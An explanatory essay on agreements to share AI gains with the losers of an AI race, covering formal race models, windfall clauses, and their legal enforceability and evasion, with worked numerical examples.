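# Agreements to share AI gains with the losers of an AI race

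## What a sharing deal is and why it might slow a race

In a sharing deal, competitors racing to build the most advanced AI agree, before anyone has won, that the winner will give others part of what it gains. The competitors may be companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or states, especially the United States and China. Several of them openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, and the even more capable systems that many writers call superintelligence. The competitor furthest ahead is the leader, and any competitor behind it is a laggard.

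Some people favor such deals because they think it is fair for everyone else to get something if AI makes a handful of firms or countries enormously rich. Another argument is that the deals would improve safety, because a competitor that could tolerate losing has less reason to skimp on testing or to cheat on an agreement to slow down. Whether this is right depends heavily on what competitors think happens to whoever comes second.

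### Why second place might be worth so little

In most industries a company can do well in second place, but AI may be different because AI systems now do much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that went into its codebase, and its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company adds that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. The extreme of this trend is recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor. By September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), was asking for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on the ground that recursive self-improvement had started to happen across the industry.

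If a laggard is six months behind and everyone works at the same speed, it stays six months behind. But suppose the leader builds a system that triples the speed of its research. By the time the laggard has built the same system, the leader has done eighteen months' worth of further work, and if that work speeds it up again, the gap keeps growing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives this compounding as one reason the United States might get powerful AI well before other countries.

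The final worry is that one actor gains a decisive advantage, a lead so large that no other actor can force it to do anything, including keep its promises. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this as the power to take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. Such an advantage may never exist. Patell and Guest point out that a state seeking dominance would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to below disastrous levels, and that many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. But a government that merely suspects a decisive advantage is possible may still develop AI recklessly to keep up, or attack before its rival gains one.

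### What this does to safety and to slowdowns

If a team expects the first finisher to take everything, each month of testing lowers its chance of winning that prize. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, warned that competitors trying to be first may accept a higher existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, in return for speed. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's work, doubted that safety and capability conflict in practice, since customers may reward careful companies. That seems right for products people buy and use every day, but the argument is weaker for the last stretch of a race if the prize there is dominance and customers no longer matter much.

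Agreements to slow down face the same pressure. According to Anthropic, the incentive to defect quietly from a pause is "enormous, because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", and a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Even a state that doesn't want to cheat has to worry that the other side will.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) responds to critics who conclude from this that no moratorium can hold. In its formal model, restraint can serve a state's own interest once the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefits of supremacy, though the room for this currently looks limited. *Against racing to AGI* goes further and argues that racing is in no actor's interest, not even the likely winner's. Most warnings about AI are meant to persuade governments and companies that a disaster would do great harm. A sharing deal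 would instead reduce the benefits of supremacy. If it did, restraint could be in the interest of even someone who thinks disaster fairly unlikely.

### The basic idea in one example

In this invented example, two equally matched companies are competing for a prize worth 100. Each can run a final safety test or skip it. A company that skips the test while its rival runs it raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60%. If both skip, each has a 50% chance again. If the winner skipped the test, its system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both companies with nothing. The table shows what one company can expect to receive on average, first if the winner keeps the whole prize and then if a deal gives the winner 55 and the loser 45.

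| What the two companies do | Winner takes 100, loser 0 | Winner takes 55, loser 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 50 | 50 |
| This company skips, its rival tests | 54 | 47.7 |
| This company tests, its rival skips | 40 | 46.3 |
| Both skip | 45 | 45 |

If the prize is undivided, each side does better by skipping tests, whatever its rival does. Skipping yields 54 rather than 50 if the rival tests, and 45 rather than 40 if the rival skips. So both skip, and both do worse than if both had tested. If the prize is split, each side does better by testing, whatever its rival does. Neither side's motives nor the size of the prize has changed, but ten extra points of winning chance are now worth 1 instead of 10, which is too little to justify the risk.

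The size of the loser's share matters a lot. In this example, a consolation payment of 10 changes nothing, and the loser has to get about 36 before testing is the better choice in every case. Researchers have built race models with more careful assumptions, and the share needed depends on those assumptions.

Two evenly matched companies that both test have a reason to sign, because the deal removes the chance of ending up with zero while leaving each company's expected payoff at 50. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extend the point to states. They argue that a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources after superintelligence is worth more than a 20% chance of all of it, and that a leader should prefer a sure 80% of a very large total to an 80% chance of the whole. This relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a second fortune does less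 for its owner than the first. *Superintelligence 28* notes, however, that people may go on wanting more wealth for much longer if it can buy extra years of life and not just more entertainment that nobody has time for.

### Bostrom's common good principle

The idea of agreeing early goes back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Its chapter on collaboration proposes a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity, guided by widely held ethical ideals. The principle was to be a moral norm, at least at first. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 28*, early collaboration is helped by people not knowing who stands to gain most, but it is hard to arrange while few people think the project important. A norm could start to take hold right away, and law or treaty could follow.

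Bostrom gave examples of firmer promises. A company could pledge that profits above some very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, would go to all of humanity. Signing should cost almost nothing, because any given company is so unlikely to reach the ceiling. States could agree that if one country's economy ever exceeded 90% of the world's output, the excess would go to everyone.

The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene gave much the same reason for acting early in the *shared benefit principle* (2018), a commentary from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology. He said the time to declare that AI is not a private good is "before we know who really has it". MacAskill and Moorhouse say that if everyone waits until somebody has superintelligence, that party will no longer have an incentive to share.

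### Five kinds of deal

Later proposals differ in what is shared and who receives it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed Bostrom's suggestion for companies into the best-known detailed proposal for sending profits to the public. A windfall clause is a company's advance commitment to give away a set part of any extremely large profits from AI. The company owes nothing if its profits stay below a set threshold.

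A company could also give shares in itself to citizens or to its rivals. If two competitors each own a large block of the other's shares, each owns part of whichever one wins. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, mentions a public version, a proposed "AI Growth Bond" that would acquire shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Shareholders also have a claim on ordinary profits, so they don't have to wait for a windfall.

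Between states, the usual offer is technology or access to it. Clare and colleagues list computing power, technical training, datasets and subsidized use of advanced models. Much of this is development policy for countries far from the front of any race. But Clare and colleagues also describe a strategic motive, which is to calm competition by making losing seem less bad. A leading state might then offer access on condition that the recipient not build the most dangerous systems itself.

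A deal can also give the loser power over the winner's decisions. For example, the loser might get a vote on when the winner trains a more powerful system, or a veto over using that system against other countries. A laggard that fears what the winner will do may care more about these powers than about any payment.

Finally, a laggard can offer the leader labor and other help. OpenAI's 2018 charter has a stop-and-assist clause, which promises that OpenAI will stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before it does. Although the laggard gives and the leader receives, the clause belongs with the other sharing deals because a laggard is unlikely to make such a promise unless it expects to share somehow in what the leader builds.

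### A gift to humanity may do nothing for the rival

A generous promise by the winner does not always reduce the pressure to race. Suppose the winner in the two-company example must give half of its prize to the public, while the loser still gets nothing. Against a rival that tests, testing now brings 25 and skipping brings 27. Every number in the first column of the table has halved, so skipping still brings more, and a company that cares only about its own returns will still skip the test.

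The loser's position looks no better in dollars. If a winner divided $500 billion equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $60, including the founders of the losing company.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) conflates paying the rival with paying humanity. It recommends a windfall clause to guarantee the second mover a payoff. In the model, though, a share paid to the rival removes the pressure to deploy early, and the clause that O'Keefe and colleagues designed pays humanity. The clause might still help for reasons the example leaves out. A disaster could kill the racers as well as deprive them of the prize, in which case a smaller prize makes the gamble less attractive. Or a laggard may be racing mainly because it expects the leader to share with nobody, and a credible promise to share with the public would address that concern.

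### Money, power and promises

Deals also differ in how much they change who holds power. Benefit-sharing changes this little, because it gives others only money, services or access. Power-sharing gives them votes, vetoes, military capability or model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained AI system, which let the recipient run it independently). Windfall payments are benefit-sharing, as is supervised use of a model that the owner can switch off. Equity can be either, depending on whether the shares carry votes. The boundary is blurry, because a large enough payment that the giver cannot take back will eventually buy power too.

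Either kind can fail through a commitment problem, in which a deal that is good for both sides collapses because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it. Patell and Guest call a commitment credible when adversaries believe that the party making it will uphold it. In the classic case, from the study of war, a rising state would gladly pay a declining one to keep the peace. If it cannot hand over enough today, it has to promise the rest for later, when it will be strong enough to refuse. The declining state can foresee this and may decide to fight while it still has a chance. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several kinds of conflict to this one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. An AI sharing deal looks like an awkward case of it, since nearly all of the payment would have to come from gains that do not exist yet.

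Some people think sharing deals would work because competitors who found second place good enough would slow down out of self-interest. MacAskill and Moorhouse lean this way, though they call making the commitments credible "very challenging". Others reply that a share of the money will not reassure a government that fears for its independence. Tan proposes sharing the economic returns, but also describes second place as a loss of military, geopolitical and economic sovereignty, which a share of the returns would not obviously restore.

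The most pessimistic view is that the winner will not pay at all. A commenter on *Superintelligence 28* wrote that everyone would support the common good principle beforehand, but "once any party gains an advantage they are not likely to share". The commenter's only hope was for the parties to entangle their projects so early and thoroughly that none could seize sole control by cheating.

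## The case that sharing the prize makes rivals more careful

We assume for now that the winner always pays. Several formal models support the idea that competitors take more care when the gap between winning and losing is smaller, but the models differ on how much sharing is needed. That amount also depends on who receives the money.

### Effort in a contest for a prize

Two companies compete for a prize worth 100. One puts in effort x and the other effort y, both measured in the same units as the prize. Each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so the first company wins with probability x/(x + y). Economists call this a Tullock contest. Neither company gets its effort back, whether it wins or loses.

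Now let a deal guarantee the loser a share s of the prize. The loser gets 100s and the winner keeps 100(1 − s). Each company can count on 100s whatever happens, so the two are really competing for the remaining 100(1 − 2s). The first company's expected payoff is

100s + 100(1 − 2s) × x/(x + y) − x

It will raise its effort until one more unit adds exactly one unit of expected winnings. Its chance of winning rises at the rate y/(x + y)², so it stops where

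100(1 − 2s) × y/(x + y)² = 1

The companies are identical and end up at the same effort. Setting y equal to x turns the fraction into 1/(4x), which gives

x = (1 − 2s) × 100/4

Without a deal, each company spends 25, so together they spend half the prize of 100. If the loser is guaranteed a quarter of the prize, each spends 12.5, and if the prize is split evenly, neither spends anything. Each company wins half the time in every case, so the quarter guarantee raises its expected payoff from 25 to 37.5. This gives even a company that doesn't care about safety a reason to sign.

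However, a company inside the deal collects its share even if it spends nothing. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model the race as a contest in which every team pays for its research, and find that only the most competitive teams take part if the winner takes all. A consolation prize open to anyone would give weaker teams a reason to enter, so a deal probably needs a fixed list of members.

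A larger problem is that lower effort makes AI safer if companies cut back on speed, but not if they cut back on testing. We can only see how sharing affects safety in a model where companies choose how safe to be.

### Why the laggard limits the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

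A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to a rival, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins, but the runner-up determines how safely. Call the leader's safety S and its lead in capability Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below S − Δ, and that is then its chance of ending up with a working AI. If it holds back, the leader wins and the runner-up can expect (1 − e)S. It will hold back as long as

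(1 − e)S ≥ S − Δ, or in other words S ≤ Δ/e

So the winner's safety is Δ/e if the lead is smaller than the enmity, and 1 if the lead is larger. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. The leader would like to be more careful, but then the runner-up would gain by overtaking it. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety of 0.4 and expect a payoff of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for holding back.

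Some behavioral evidence suggests that laggards are the ones tempted to cut corners. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also reacted to their opponent's last move. People playing a stylized game are very different from company boards or governments, but the result fits the model's logic.

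Less enmity makes the race much safer. If two teams' capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the average risk of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formula is about 42% at an enmity of 1, 23% at 0.5, and 12% at 0.25. They suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. They were also surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The two teams in this example would then choose total safety at an enmity of 0.5. This is another reason to make agreements early, before it becomes clear who is ahead.

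### Adding a windfall clause

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends this model by letting the winner give a pledged fraction of the prize, τ, to good causes. It leaves out the profit thresholds and other terms of real windfall clauses. A company's donation enmity, d, is 0 if it values donated money as much as its own profits and 1 if it places no value on donated money.

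With the clause, success is worth 1 − τd to the winner instead of 1. To the loser, it is worth (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d). The behavior of both sides depends only on the ratio of these two values, and it turns out that the clause has the same effect as multiplying enmity by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

In the earlier case, the lead was 0.2 and the enmity was 0.5. If the companies pledge half the prize to causes with a donation enmity of 0.2, the factor is 0.5/0.9, and effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. The winner's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. A working AI is now worth only 0.9 to the winner, but it is much more likely to work, so the winner's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65. The leader gains from giving away half its prize because the laggard is less tempted to overtake.

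This result depends heavily on the donation enmity. A value of 0.2 means that a company values every dollar it gives away as much as 80 cents it keeps. That might describe a founder with strong views about philanthropy, but it is harder to believe of a company with ordinary shareholders. At a donation enmity of 1, the factor equals 1, so the clause does nothing for safety and leaves both companies poorer.

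Bova and colleagues model only donations, but the same arithmetic applies to a payment to the rival. Suppose the winner pays the loser a quarter of the prize, and each company values the other's money half as much as its own. Success is then worth 0.875 to the winner and 0.625 to the loser, and safety rises to 0.70.

| What happens to the prize | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
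|---|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps it all | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Half goes to causes both companies value highly (donation enmity 0.2) | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Half goes to causes neither company values (donation enmity 1) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A quarter goes to the rival | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

Paying the rival a quarter of the prize is nearly as good for safety as giving half to causes that both companies value highly, and it works even when the companies have no charitable motives.

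### When companies would sign

A company might stay out and let the others make the sacrifice. Bova and colleagues deal with this by having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. Each company then only has to decide whether it prefers a race in which everyone has signed to one in which nobody has.

One measure of a clause's appeal is how little the companies can like the causes it funds and still be willing to sign. The less they like the causes, the higher their donation enmity, d. If the companies pledge the entire prize, they have nothing left to race for, so safety is complete and each company gets 1 − d. They will accept this if it is more than they expect from an ordinary race, so the highest acceptable donation enmity is 1 minus the expected payoff without a clause.

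Companies therefore gain more from joining the agreement when the race is more dangerous, because a dangerous race is worth less to everyone in it. With two companies, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities of up to 2, the highest acceptable donation enmity is about 0.42. With five companies it is about 0.67, so they would sign even if they liked the causes less than they liked a rival winning. Bova and colleagues sensibly warn against making the race more dangerous to get companies to sign.

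The argument depends on the companies believing in the danger. A company that thinks disaster is unlikely expects to do well from the race as it is and has much less reason to give anything up, so companies that judge the risk differently will also disagree about the deal.

Companies can agree to a clause early, before they know who is ahead, or late, once they know. An early clause has to pledge the whole prize to guarantee full safety, because the race might turn out to be extremely close. With a late clause, companies can choose a pledge that fits the actual gap. In the case above, pledging about 65% is enough for full safety, and the leader's payoff rises to 0.87. In any race that would otherwise be unsafe, some late clause benefits the leader as long as donation enmity is no more than 0.5, and often when it is higher. Bova and colleagues conclude that late clauses will often be easier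 to negotiate, but they advise against waiting because it may take a long time to bring every competitor on board.

### What "credible" means in this model

Bova and colleagues also argue that an early clause is a credible commitment, meaning that companies would have no incentive to leave the agreement in the middle of the race, even after learning where they stand. They do not show that the winner would pay once the race is over.

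Even the narrower claim seems too strong. Under the paper's conditions, a leader far enough ahead to be fully safe without the clause gains nothing from it and still has to share the prize. For example, two companies with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities of up to 2 might pledge the whole prize to causes with a donation enmity of 0.2. Before they learn their capabilities, each expects a payoff of 0.8 with the clause and about 0.58 without it, so both are happy to sign. Once they learn who is ahead, the leader still gets 0.8 with the clause, but without it gets its lead divided by 0.5, up to a maximum of 1. The leader would therefore prefer no clause if its lead is more than 0.4, which happens 64% of the time.

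The damage to safety would be small, because the leaders who want to quit are the ones who would be at least 80% safe without any clause. If they all left, average safety would still be over 99%, compared with 77% if there had never been a clause. But the people waiting for the money would lose it in most cases. A laggard would lose its payment in the races where it was furthest behind.

Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner of the race might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings over payment. They reply that companies have a lot to gain from a working clause and therefore a strong incentive to find ways of making it credible. That incentive is real, but it doesn't guarantee that they will succeed. Doubts about payment also affect safety before any payment is due. If both companies think there is only an even chance that the winner will honor a pledge of half the prize,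 they will behave as if the pledge were a quarter. In the worked case, safety would be 0.51 instead of 0.72.

### Other assumptions

Requiring everybody to sign prevents free-riding, but it also gives every competitor a veto, and in a race that includes companies from rival countries, somebody may well use it. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) gives a reason to worry about such a holdout. In its model, each developer decides how much to restrain its technology, and the least restrained one sets the risk for all. The others have no reason to be more careful, since they would lose ground without making anyone safer. How reckless they all become depends only on the player who most wants to win, so an offer that satisfies the average competitor might achieve very little.

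The race model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, and no worse than a rival's victory when enmity is at its maximum. Tan also assumes a shared disaster but is more pessimistic. In Tan's account, a danger that threatens every player regardless of what that player does doesn't affect any player's decision, so only the winner's prize drives the race. If Tan is right, warnings about the danger won't slow anyone down.

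*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a race between two states in which disaster can be much worse than losing. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose the states are equally capable and fairly certain that superintelligence is possible. Under the model's equations, if the loser gets nothing, a state will keep to a mutual pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. If the loser gets 30% of what the winner gets, that threshold falls to 0.8. Persuading a state to pause while its rival keeps racing is far harder, because the threshold is 8.9 without sharing and 5.9 with it. Sharing could therefore help sustain a joint pause, but it would rarely persuade a state to pause alone.

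All of this assumes that the winner can divide the prize. Bova and colleagues say the prize could be profit, market share or economic power. Profit is easy to split, but it is less obvious how a government would share 30% of its military security.

### How much safety sharing might buy

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI labs, using illustrative numbers. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. One lab wins part of the industry's value as a prize, and labs that finish sooner are more likely to win it. The labs split the rest equally as long as there is no catastrophe.

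In the starting case, the prize makes up half of the total value, and the labs devote 50% of their computing power to capability research, finish in 18 months, and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the prize makes up only a quarter, they use about 8% of their computing power for capability research and the risk falls to 49%. A sharing deal could produce this change by taking half of the winner's prize and dividing it equally among the three labs.

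If the labs shared the whole prize equally, the risk would be 12%. That is still twice the 6% they would reach under a common limit on research, because each lab would continue to ignore most of the harm its speed does to the others.

These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chooses how much an early arrival matters so that the labs race at the assumed speed. When the starting risk is 25% instead, removing the contest for the prize closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common limit, compared with 91% in the original. Sharing the prize helps less when the labs' disregard for one another's safety causes more of the damage.

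Polborn gives a reason to doubt that partial sharing is enough. If a slight technological edge almost guarantees victory, the players will be extremely reckless even for a tiny prize. Sharing that cuts the prize for winning to a tenth achieves little if the contest has meanwhile become ten times as decisive. If AI that speeds up AI research can turn a small lead into a large one, the loser's share might have to be very close to the winner's.

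### Promising to be careful instead of promising to pay

Companies can also make promises about how they will behave during the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources toward speed and makes doom more likely once AGI arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In Polborn's earlier model, however, the danger is greatest with two competitors and falls as more join, so economists have not settled how the number of firms affects risk.

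Dziuda explained this odd result in a piece published by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. A firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, she said, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." A sharing deal would weaken that reasoning, because a firm that held back could still receive part of the gains if a rival won without causing a catastrophe.

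The commitment devices in this paper bind a firm to a slower and safer course rather than to sharing its gains. According to UChicago Harris, if rivals believe the commitment, they have a reason to slow down too, and every firm can end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such devices improve welfare in some environments. They have an important advantage over a promise to pay, because rivals can check whether a company is keeping its commitment during the race, while they can still respond. A windfall clause is tested only after somebody has won.

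A careful company gives up some of its chance of winning, and its rivals may not slow down much in response. In Gan's model, when one of the three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, only about a quarter of the reduction that a common limit would achieve.

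Sharing could interfere with this effect. Gan finds that rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and by speeding up if it is small. The starting numbers are on the boundary between these two cases. Halving the prize and sharing out the other half would make all three labs slower, but if one of them then slowed a little further on its own, the other two would speed up slightly. A sharing deal and a promise to be careful therefore work best together if every competitor agrees to both.

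In some races, firms would hold back without being paid to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the danger from getting ahead of safety research is high enough, firms that care only about profit will pace themselves, and racing is not a stable outcome. If the danger is low, they race. At levels in between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

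Combined with the windfall model, this suggests that companies are most willing to sign a sharing deal when they think the race is very dangerous, which is also when they have the most reason to slow down without one. The deal would make more difference in a race that looks only moderately dangerous, where fear alone does not hold the laggard back, but the leader has less to gain by signing in that case.

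## Windfall clauses for AI companies

In the race models, a windfall clause is a single fraction of the prize. A real clause would be a contract, and its effect on a race would depend on its terms. O'Keefe and colleagues offered their 2020 draft as a starting point and were not very confident that companies should adopt it.

### What a company would owe

An AI company signs the contract with a distributor, an organization that will receive the money and spend it for the public. Profit means the combined yearly income, before tax, of the company and all its subsidiaries.

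A windfall clause takes effect when a company's profit reaches a set share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A fixed dollar threshold could become outdated if AI made the economy grow much faster, because profits that now look like a windfall might become ordinary.

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the idea with brackets like those of an income tax. The dollar column below assumes a world product of $120 trillion, roughly today's level.

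| Yearly profit as a share of world product | The same in dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $6 trillion, or 5% of world product. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion), and 20% of the remaining $4.8 trillion ($960 billion). The total is about $971 billion, or 16% of its profit.

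O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they expect world product to be $268 trillion. The company would owe $488 billion. If world product were $120 trillion, it would owe $771 billion, because the same profit would be a much larger share of the economy.

When the paper was written, Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm profitable enough to owe anything. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of world product, and the paper found no firm in history that had reached 1%. The 1% rate in the second bracket is close to what a large American company typically gives to charity already. Its main purposes are to get the company used to paying while the sums are small and to give a court evidence that the company meant to be bound.

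### Why a company might sign

The expected cost of signing a windfall clause looks low. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onward. If the company discounts future costs at 10% a year, the commitment has a present cost of about $650 million. By comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave around $410 million in that year alone.

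But this figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the payments start in 10 years instead of 41, and the chance of owing them is 10%, the same formula gives a cost of about $170 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing is cheap only while success is distant or unlikely. They say that managers doing their duty to shareholders should be less willing to sign as their company's prospects improve, so the companies whose signatures would matter most are the least likely to sign.

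In return for signing, a company might find it easier to hire researchers who care about the social effects of their work, and might win some goodwill from customers. These benefits would start when it signed, decades before any large payment.

The most important benefit is probably political. A government may hesitate to seize a company or tax it heavily if its citizens expect to share in the company's success, and other countries expecting payments would also object. In 1946 the mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which had made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo, offered the colonial government money for social welfare because it feared criticism and nationalization. The governor declined the offer because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

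AI companies now have similar reasons to worry. *A Majority of Americans Now Support Seizing Wealth From AI Industry* (Landymore, 2026) reports a survey in which most Americans favored forcing AI companies to put half their stock into a public fund. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, among other things. A windfall clause would insure them only partly, because a private contract cannot stop a legislature from also taxing the same profits.

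### Whether directors may agree to it

Directors manage a company on behalf of its shareholders, so a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars could seem like a breach of duty. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts apply the business judgment rule. Under this rule, courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest. Directors may also make charitable gifts on the theory that goodwill helps the company.

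The gifts also have to be reasonable. Delaware courts take guidance from federal tax law, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. In the one case on this point, a court approved a settlement that included a company's gifts to a museum, although the parties disagreed about whether the gifts came to 7% or as much as 17% of its net income. The company earning 5% of world product would owe 16% every year, well above the 10% guideline.

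O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They compare the promise to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million, and he eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them. That sum would have been absurd pay for the head of a small company, but the options were reasonable when Facebook granted them because they might have ended up worth very little.

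The argument is convincing for a company that signs long before any windfall. It weakens as the windfall approaches, because the expected cost grows and directors can no longer call the windfall remote. Bova and colleagues found that a clause is often easier to negotiate late in a race, but signing late would also make it harder to defend in court.

A large gift should be easier to justify at some AI companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires the directors of such a corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

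China's company law requires firms to "bear social responsibilities", and governments there encourage corporate giving. O'Keefe and colleagues see this as promising but stress that none of them is an expert in Chinese law.

### How a court could enforce it

If the distributor promises something in return, such as setting up programs and publicizing the company's role, the clause is an ordinary contract. Even without a promise in return, American courts often enforce promises to charities. California and New York require that someone relied on the promise, but a distributor that had built an organization to handle the money would probably meet that test. If the company then refused to pay, the distributor could sue for the debt.

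Shareholders might sue to stop the payment. Delaware courts usually give them about three years to do so, starting when the company signs the contract, not when it pays. A clause signed ten years before the windfall would therefore be fairly safe. Courts are also reluctant to cancel the contract rights of an innocent party, such as the distributor.

A company with enough influence over the distributor could negotiate its debt away, since the two parties to a contract can usually agree to change it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving companies some say in how the money is spent, to make signing more attractive, but this would make the distributor less independent. A losing competitor couldn't enforce the clause unless the contract gave it that right.

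O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that the company pay the distributor's legal fees and give it access to any AI that would help in court. These measures would work only if the company still had to obey judges. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company this powerful might bribe or threaten officials instead.

### How a company could avoid paying

The simplest way to evade a windfall clause is to move profits to a subsidiary or parent company that never signed it. A well-drafted clause would prevent this by binding the parent and counting the profits of every company in the group. Paying the money out to shareholders first would not work, because a company may distribute only what is left after accounting for its debts.

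Selling the technology to a company outside the agreement is also of limited use for avoiding the clause, because the sale price counts as profit and the seller owes part of it. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that shareholders would lose from any sale for less than the technology's full value to the company before payments under the clause.

Reinvestment is a more serious problem, and the draft leaves it largely unsolved. A company that spends all its income on research and rented computing power reports no profit and owes nothing, however powerful it becomes. Buying data centers outright reduces profit more slowly, because accountants spread the cost over several years. AI companies already spend on this scale. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. A leader trying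 to extend its lead would have good reasons to keep spending even without a clause, so it would be hard to prove that it was dodging payment.

One remedy is to base the obligation on the company's market value. Managers can't easily lower this without angering shareholders, and it reflects expected future profits as well as current ones. The company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit, but it could pay in shares.

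A company could also try to redefine the windfall by arguing for a higher estimate of world product, which would make its own share look smaller. Economists might disagree about how to measure output when AI is making many goods far cheaper, so it would help to name a body such as the World Bank to supply the figure. O'Keefe and colleagues say the clause could also excuse a company when its combined burden of taxes and donations became too high. A friendly government might then pass a mild tax so that the company could ask for relief. In their longer report, they propose that an independent body decide which taxes count.

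Finally, the company could move abroad. The contract would still bind it, and keeping profits in a low-tax country would not reduce what it owes if the clause counts worldwide profits. But the move could put its assets beyond the reach of the court meant to enforce payment. The contract should therefore name courts whose judgments other countries will enforce, though this is little help if the new host government wants to protect the company.

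### What the clause does to a race

A windfall clause lowers the winner's gain. O'Keefe and colleagues treat this mostly as a drawback because it could discourage innovation, but some discouragement is useful in a dangerous race.

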